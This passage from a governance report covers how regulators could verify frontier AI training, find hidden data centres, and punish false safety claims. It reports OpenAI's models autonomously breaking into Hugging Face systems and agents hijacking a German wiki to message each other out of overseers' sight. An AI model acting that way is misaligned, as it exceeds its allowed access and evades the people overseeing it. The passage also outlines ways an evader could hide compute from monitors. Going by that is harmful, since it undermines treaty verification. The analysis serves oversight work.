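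Liang and colleagues generated proofs for parts of the computation. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. An auditor could use this method to confirm a model's perplexity on text the auditor chooses, which is the measurement OpenAI's proposed limit would need. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer has a better one.

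The time needed to prove a model's answers has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) took between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times faster than an earlier system, zkLLM, although part of the gain came from a better chip. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but another system, FlashProve, hides them and runs at a similar speed. At Sable's speed, proving a safety test with 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take one chip about two or three days. Proving the predictions made while training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take one chip at least 4,800 years, not counting the time to prove the updates to its weights.

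*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that proofs for frontier models still require research because producing one with every answer takes far too much computation. This is a fair judgement for a commercial service with a billion users, but a safety test needs far fewer answers, so computation may soon stop being the main obstacle for medium-sized models.

Proofs can require much less computation if the checker accepts less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer hashes all of a model's intermediate results and reveals only a few random paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, producing the hash took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the checker sees some of the weights along those paths, and a small falsification can go undetected, as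 it can when an inspector re-runs a sample.

### What is ready and what isn't

Three reports from 2024 and 2025 considered how long it would take to make methods like these work against a determined state. They largely agree that technical checks aren't ready, but differ on what to use in the meantime.

| Report | Usable first | Needs research | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Most technical methods, including a trusted data centre | Years for most; under two years to design and test one security device that could be added to existing chips |
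| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work | Chip security, network devices, and sensors combined with re-running | Depends on funding, pilot projects and expert attempts to break the methods |
| Harack and colleagues | Security features already on some AI chips | Network devices and the neutral data centre | Months for some outside devices; several years for new chip features; a few years for the whole system |

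The six approaches in Baker and colleagues' report are the three kinds of human source and the three kinds of technology in that row of the table. The report argues that each approach, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so if one failed, the others could still work. It also warns that people will probably be able to get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

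Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They judge that states can't yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They estimate that outside devices would take months, which seems plausible for building a working device, but learning whether it withstands a hostile government would probably take longer. Kimpson's monitor caught every hidden episode until someone corrupted the reference, and inspectors would need to find weaknesses like that before a treaty depended on the device. Baker and colleagues say accurate monitoring may require a sensor or network device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

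Research in 2026 has made several of these methods more concrete, but mostly on single chips, on small models or on paper. Plans for international agreements still rely heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and four included cryptographic proofs of training, which are currently impractical at scale. Re-running declared work was no more common than these proofs, which is a little surprising, since it takes much less computation and needs no new mathematics. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, though a state has to be willing to grant that access.

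### Undeclared computing and tampered hardware

Re-running, secure-chip reports and zero-knowledge proofs all start from what the developer has declared. A developer can prove that it trained Model M exactly as it said and still have trained another model elsewhere. Sensors and network devices can reveal undeclared work inside a data centre that inspectors know about, but finding a hidden data centre requires other evidence, such as chip sales or a whistleblower.

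Most of these methods also depend on hardware that somebody could alter. A government might order a chipmaker to add a hidden feature, or open the chips after delivery and extract their keys. Zero-knowledge proofs are the exception, because the inspector can check them on its own computer. However, they are the furthest from covering a frontier training run. Inspectors can reduce the risk by combining methods that rely on different equipment, since two checks that depend on the same compromised chip could fail together.

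MIRI notes that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. This matters more when the party under inspection is a state, which may have its own chip factories and intelligence services and can keep foreign inspectors out of both. A company that buys its chips from an independent manufacturer would find tampering much harder to arrange and keep secret, so a domestic regulator can start relying on signed chip reports well before a treaty inspector can.

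## Finding violations that nobody declared

Audits and proofs cover only what a developer declares. To find a hidden training run, a regulator has to look for the chips, electricity or people involved, without the developer's help.

### Acquisition, detection and escape

*How to Catch a GPU*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, starts from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under supervision. This divides enforcement into three jobs:

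- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means following newly made chips until they reach a supervised data centre.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that their owners didn't declare.
- Preventing escape means making sure that supervised chips do only permitted work, for example with inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices.

The paper sorts the measures in eight published proposals by purpose. It lists 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and only 8 for detecting hidden capacity. Two of the proposals, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, have no detection measures. Only two proposals include efforts to find illegal chip sales, and only one would restrict cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

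Counting kinds of measure is a crude way to compare proposals, since one good inspectorate may achieve more than five weak ideas. But the neglect of detection matters, because the paper concludes that detection is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous models need less computing power. Inspectors can switch off supervised chips as a last resort, and governments can stop factories from making new ones, but a hidden data centre has to be found before anyone can switch it off.

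### What a hidden training run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. This is well below its advertised speed, partly because it is often waiting for data. One chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so finishing a training run of 10^27 operations in that time takes about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips use about 400 megawatts (MW), as much power as 300,000 American homes.

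Newer chips use less electricity for the same work. The table assumes that a newer chip does four times as much useful work as an H100 and uses twice as much power. It includes 10^25 operations because that is the EU's threshold and the one Anthropic wants California to adopt.

| Operations in 100 days | With H100s | With newer chips | Satellites | Power records | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
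| 10^27 | 290,000 chips, 400 MW | 72,000 chips, 200 MW | Very likely to show the site | An exceptional load, unless the site makes its own power | A huge purchase, but smaller than the gap in today's records |
| 10^26 | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 7,200 chips, 20 MW | Likely to show it, unless the operator hides the cooling | One of many hundreds of similar loads | Easy to split among several buyers |
| 10^25 | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 720 chips, 2 MW | Likely to miss it | One of thousands of similar loads | Easy to lose |

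Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, everything fits in a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program searching satellite images for known data centres recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

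That result is encouraging for the larger runs, but nobody was hiding those data centres. An evader could put the chips underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. The paper therefore considers a site with 100,000 H100s difficult to conceal but can't rule out a hidden one with 10,000. Satellite images also can't show what a data centre is doing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325, and the owner of each would have to account for it.

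Power records help narrow the list, because data centres use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. The regulator also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which it probably won't get in a state that is hiding something, and an evader can generate its own power.

### Following the chips

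Sales records can reveal a hidden training run before it starts. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record every chip as it leaves the factory, check it again after packaging and installation, and require permission for any later transfer. If they missed no chips, regulators would have to search only for those made before tracking began.

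But if factories made 10 million chips a year, an evader could collect the 29,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run by diverting only 0.3% of a year's production. With newer chips, 0.07% would be enough. The people running a tracking system therefore need to follow up even small discrepancies.

The existing stock is a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world total at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work would probably leave about a million unaccounted for, according to the paper. If one party held all of those and they performed like H100s, it could do about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Sales records alone therefore can't yet rule out even the largest run in the table, although one party is unlikely to have so many of the missing chips.

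The buyer's name may also reveal little about who controls the chips. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls, responded with guidance confirming that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad also needs a licence (BIS, 2026). A register of chips should therefore name the ultimate owner as well as the company that placed the order.

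### Making the signal smaller

An evader can reduce the signs of a run by taking longer. Spread over 300 days, a 10^26 run needs only about 2,400 newer chips and less than 7 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect well. The delay may be acceptable to a state trying to get ahead of rivals who have agreed to stop.

The evader can also scatter its chips. If it divides 29,000 H100s among 30 sites, each uses about 1.4 MW and looks like an ordinary commercial building from above. But every site needs a landlord, technicians and a power connection. If each site has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. At 1% per site, it is about 26%. So scattering helps the evader only if small sites are much harder to find than big ones, which they seem to be.

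Scattered training is also slower, because the chips constantly have to exchange results over long distances. Better methods could reduce this slowdown. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that an agreement might have to ban research into decentralised training because such research would undermine the agreement's verification system. Scher works at MIRI, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

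The most lasting problem is that algorithms keep improving. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 10^26 in two years and 10^25 in four. The evader will then have moved from the top row of the table to the bottom one, even though the satellites are as good as before. Some of this has already happened, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations.

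Drafters can respond by lowering the limit, but a lower limit is harder to enforce. One of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 290 H100s could perform in about 100 days, and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Limits like these may be necessary if small runs become dangerous, but no known method can reliably find clusters that small from outside.

### Renting chips abroad

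A party may not need to own any chips, because it can rent them from a data centre in another country, where its own regulator sees neither the hardware nor the electricity bill. American export controls used to leave this route open. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. A company in China could therefore use chips abroad that could not have been shipped to it without a licence.

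A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by stopping customers from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

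The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. In 100 days, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for a single model. Data centres that work as a unified whole count as one. Data centres already providing this much computing to the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

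The low threshold makes the rule hard to evade at a single site. To do 10^26 operations in 100 days, a customer would need about 38 data centres, each just below the threshold, and these might count as linked if the customer connected them to train one model. The rule is weaker in that its licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese developer that rents through a front company in a country the rule doesn't cover may look like any other customer, and the data centre's operator may prefer not to ask who is behind the company.

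The rule also wasn't written for AI safety. Its provision on remote access doesn't require an American or European developer to get a licence to rent the same chips for a dangerous experiment. A safety regulator would need every large provider to identify its customers and report unusually large jobs, whatever the customer's nationality. Only two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include such checks. The January 2026 conditions for certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, offer a precedent because they require the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

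### The people who know

A hidden training run also needs engineers, electricians, purchasing staff and managers, any of whom might report it. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many people who might notice a secret data centre, such as electricians and buyers. However, California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking.

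The EU has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. 高 describes two other channels. Any person or company can complain about a suspected violation, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider hasn't met its duties towards them. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026). The reporting tool could be useful against a developer that sells in Europe but trains elsewhere, since an engineer in San Francisco can use it to report to the Commission.

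Fear can offset the greater risk of exposure that comes with a large staff. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden run has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it that year is about 14% with 30 people and about 78% with 300. If fear makes each person ten times less likely to talk, the chance with 300 people falls back to about 14%. Intimidation can therefore protect an evader as much as cutting the staff by nine-tenths.

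A state can stop its staff from revealing a violation much more easily than a company can. It can imprison an engineer or threaten the engineer's family, and it can tell most of the staff very little. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and most of them didn't know what they were making. The American public didn't learn of the project until the bombing of Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union had informants inside the project. This suggests that intelligence agencies may learn of a secret that no whistleblower reveals, though they may also keep it to themselves.

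Loyalty can keep employees silent as effectively as fear. If they believe that a rival would do something worse, they may all stay silent for the same reason, and a violation known to 300 people may be only slightly more likely to be reported than one known to 30.

Rewards can persuade some people to report violations. Scher points to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This works only when sanctions are large. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is poor compensation for a well-paid engineer who may never work in the industry again. A $900 million penalty would bring a reward of at least $90 million. A treaty organisation would need its own fund to pay rewards when a state refuses to pay its penalty. Scher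 also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Without it, a large reward is of little use to someone in a dictatorship.

Interviews can reach people who would never come forward. An inspector might ask several engineers separately which projects they worked on in March and compare their answers with each other and with the company's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they inspect. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could also frighten the interviewee into silence. Scher also suggests polygraphs, but they are much weaker because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

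All of these methods will become less useful as AI systems take over research. A project in which AI agents write the code and run the experiments needs fewer employees, and an agent won't necessarily report a violation. A regulator should therefore set up reporting channels and rewards now, while developers still need large teams, and shouldn't assume they will work as well in a few years.

### How outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack

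Reporting duties are supposed to make companies tell a regulator about serious incidents, so that it doesn't have to search for them. The attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a discouraging test of these duties. The victim, Hugging Face, published first, announcing on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the attackers were its own models and that its security team had also noticed the activity. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about that summer's incidents only because the companies involved chose to disclose them.

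Hugging Face would presumably have published even if OpenAI had kept quiet, but outsiders might then never have learned whose models were responsible. The attack was also conspicuous, with more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. The incidents at Anthropic support the argument better, because nobody detected them until the company searched its old records after OpenAI's announcement.

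The law seems to have required very little. Jonathan Snow, of California's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer also counts, but only if the model does so outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered it "far from clear" whether the attack would trigger duties under California, New York or Illinois law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

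The EU's reporting duty may have a similar gap. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty relates to market access. The duty may therefore not cover the unreleased model, but this argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was already public.

In another episode that spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Reuters learned of this from a research publication and two sources, according to PYMNTS. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", so outsiders need the date to tell whether OpenAI complied. Regulators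 should publish the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report. Doing so would rarely reveal anything sensitive.

A better law would require a report whenever a model gains access to someone else's system without permission, even if nobody is hurt and even if the developer has never released the model. California already requires summaries of internal risks, but these can't replace such a report because they describe only what the developer thinks might go wrong. They are also due only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

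Victims should report incidents too, because comparing their reports with developers' reports gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, victims report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the victims' 20 incidents, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all incidents, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 appear on neither. The real number missed is probably higher, since both groups are more likely to report obvious incidents than subtle ones. The regulator can also investigate the eight incidents that victims reported and developers did not.

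### Banned research that needs little computing

Some proposed treaties would also restrict research itself, because better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing every year. Such research can be extremely easy to hide. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server and, on the earlier estimate, use about 11 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

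Turning a promising idea into a better frontier model is harder to conceal. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help much more at large scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips.

Scher uses this in one of 28 mechanisms for checking a research ban. Inspectors would require anyone training a model on a supervised cluster to submit the code, and automated tools would search it for new methods that matter to frontier AI. A laboratory could still invent a method on eight hidden chips, but it could not use it on the largest known clusters without exposing it. The check fails if the laboratory also has a large hidden data centre, or if it can disguise the new method as an old one.

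For companies that openly employ AI researchers, Scher favours automated review of their code and of what they ask AI models to do. To protect trade secrets, the reviewing system would alert a human inspector only when it found a possible violation. But someone must ensure that the company submits all its code and that the reviewing AI isn't easy to fool. Testing the company's models for unexplained improvements could also warn of a violation, though evaluators can't yet predict precisely how good a model should be from the computing and data that went into it.

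Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for a treaty organisation to interview many of them. A ban would also discourage most law-abiding people from doing this work. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. The estimate could easily be too low if governments secretly funded the work or if AI systems did most of it.

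Scher still considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden cluster can run both the researchers and their experiments, so inspectors may have hardly anyone to interview. Scher is uncertain how well a ban could work and warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A treaty could limit that danger by banning only experiments large enough for inspectors to find, but the ban would then miss at least half of the techniques in the study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

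## Punishing false safety claims and ordering corrections

If a developer skips a test or hides a training run and publicly denies it, a regulator can often punish the denial more easily than the conduct, because it has to prove only that the statement was false, not how dangerous the conduct was. The regulator may also be able to order the developer to correct the violation, which can cost the developer far more than a fine.

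### What a regulator has to prove

To punish a false claim, a regulator usually has to show that:

- the developer stated a fact, meaning something that evidence can confirm or refute
- the statement was false, or left out so much that it was misleading
- the falsehood was material, meaning important enough to influence the people who relied on it
- under some laws, the speaker knew that the statement was false or was careless about whether it was true

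"We take safety seriously" isn't a statement of fact in this sense, because no document could show that a company takes safety less seriously than it says. Lawyers call such statements puffery. In 2019 an American appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of the insurer Cigna, which had praised its own integrity while struggling to comply with Medicare rules. The court found the praise too general for any reasonable investor to rely on.

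"We ran the biological-risk test on Model M before releasing it" is a statement of fact. The test records and release date show whether it is true, a customer or regulator would care, and the person who signed it knew or could easily have found out.

Opinions and promises are harder to punish. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. A company that says it believes a risk is low while hiding its safety team's contrary findings may therefore be liable, but having bad reasons for a sincere belief usually isn't enough. Breaking a promise doesn't make it a false statement, so a prosecutor normally has to show that the company never meant to keep it. SB 53 avoids this problem by making it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework.

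| Claim | What would prove a violation |
|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Nothing |
| "We ran this test before release" | Test records that are missing or dated after the release |
| "We believe the risk is low" | Internal documents showing that the company believed otherwise or hid contrary results |
| "We will give each new model a risk rating" | Under SB 53, a model without a rating; under ordinary fraud law, proof that the company never intended to give one |

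### Six laws compared

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely believed a false claim without checking it doesn't meet the exception. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote mentions only large developers, so a smaller one can apparently break the ban without facing this fine.

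| Law | Who enforces it | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; missing documents and incident reports; breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | Exempt if also reasonable |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | State attorney general | False statements and missing reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably treated as in California, whose law it resembles |
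| AI Act (EU) | European Commission | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models; false, incomplete or misleading answers; refusing access; ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine without intent or negligence |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | No general defence, since a claim only has to be likely to deceive |
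| FTC Act (federal) | Federal Trade Commission | Claims and omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually no fine for a first violation; just over $50,000 per violation of an existing order | No general defence |
| Securities law (federal) | Securities regulator, prosecutors and investors | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | For fraud, a criminal fine of $25 million for a company; up to 20 years in prison for a person | Usually protected, unless the speaker was reckless |

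Illinois will add yearly outside audits starting in 2028. An auditor's report could supply proof that a safety claim is false, which a prosecutor in California has to find alone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Consumer and securities laws are older and better tested than the AI laws, but they protect buyers and investors rather than the public. If a developer lies about the safeguards on a model that only its own researchers use, the lie may make no difference to anyone who pays for the company's chatbot. A consumer case could therefore fail on materiality, even if the internal model was the company's most dangerous. SB 53 and the AI Act are more useful here because they cover statements about the risk itself.

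The laws also differ on whether they punish silence. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main rule against securities fraud covers an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that says nothing about its tests therefore doesn't violate that rule, though another law may require it to disclose them.

### Two maximum fines and one lie

Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for such a company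 would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

To see how much difference this makes in the deterrence condition, suppose a false claim is worth $500 million to a developer of this size and an investigation exposes it half the time.

| Maximum fine | Investigation rate needed if exposure removes the gain | Rate needed if the developer keeps the gain | Largest gain the fine can deter if the developer keeps it |
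|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, $1 million | 2.00 (impossible) | 1,000 (impossible) | $500,000 |
| AI Act, $600 million | 0.91 | 1.67 (impossible) | $300 million |

The last column assumes that the regulator investigates every claim. California's fine can therefore deter only small violations, such as filing a report late to save some staff time. The EU's fine could deter many serious violations, but not a lie that wins a decisive lead over a rival.

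These figures apply if the lie counts as one violation, but the number of violations can matter more than the maximum for each. California's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation. Yet in 2022 a state appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty under this law and a similar one on advertising, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The trial court had found hundreds of thousands of violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. SB 53 doesn't specify how many violations occur when millions of people read one false sentence. A legislature that wants a predictable penalty should define a violation, or tie the fine to revenue as the EU does.

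Orders can deter more than either fine. Suppose the same developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or about $11 million a day. An order that kept its models off that market for 55 days would cost it as much as the maximum fine, and the loss would grow until it complied. It would also lose customers to rivals, some permanently.

### From an information request to a recall

The European Commission can use its powers over general-purpose models in roughly this order:

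1. It requests documents and information (Article 91 of the AI Act).
2. It evaluates the model, either itself or through outside experts, and can demand the access it needs (Article 92).
3. It orders the developer to meet a neglected duty or reduce a risk (Article 93).
4. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, withdraws the model or recalls it (also Article 93).
5. It fines the developer (Article 101).

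The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before imposing a fine. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it can also fine a developer for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. This may turn out to be its most useful power, because a unit of 36 people might need only an afternoon to show that a developer gave the wrong date for a test, but could spend a year trying to show that a model is too dangerous to sell.

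Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. Agreeing on commitments is faster than a contested order, but they must be as precise as any other rule. A promise such as "We will strengthen our testing process" would be as hard to enforce as the developer's original safety claim. For a developer that skipped half its tests, a useful commitment would name the missing tests, set a date for each, restrict the model until an outside evaluator has the results, and require the developer to correct its original statement as prominently as it made it.

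A recall works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch off European access. It is much less effective once people have downloaded the model's weights.

### The first requests

Reports disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests and who received them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September and covered safety, security and copyright. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. Mätzler's law firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, so it was well placed to know.

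The earlier date is almost certainly right. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission then confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

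The interview also clears up the numbers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. The safety questions went to some of the developers of the most advanced models, and Virkkunen didn't say how many or which. They covered:

- how developers keep people, or an AI system, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
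- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor use of a model after release

Virkkunen said that not every provider received the safety request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Cornelißen notes that the Commission hasn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request. The fine for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so a developer that misleads officials in an informal conversation may not face it. The Commission would do better to put its most important questions to the largest developers in writing, even when it has a good relationship with them.

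Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine on its own, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But Euractiv reports that the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one, and fines the company only if it ignores that too. A developer with something to hide may therefore gain a few weeks by staying silent, while a false answer exposes it to a fine immediately.

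By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Apparently no order, recall or fine under these powers had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of public action is weak evidence of whether the Commission will use the stronger powers.

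### Complaints about broken promises

The Midas Project made two complaints in 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "High", and Gallagher argues that under the company's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard.

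OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", and no public penalty followed.

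The September complaint is more precise. In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

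OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments under that framework, including a "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra. But The Midas Project points out that the framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk most in the news after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, in which case the argument would be about whether it had to publish them. The attorney general could check whether it did by asking for the internal assessments and their dates. The maximum fine is $3 million if each release counts as a single violation, and $12 million if every missing tier counts separately. Even the larger fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

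Gallagher describes similar problems elsewhere:

- Google released an updated reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and then that it had done additional ones.
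- xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The xAI release was in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so xAI broke only a voluntary promise. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and no court has tested its reading of any of these documents. Still, its complaints show that when promises are precise, outsiders can check them without access to the company, for example by looking for a missing tier or comparing 71.9% with 50%.

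### California v. OpenAI

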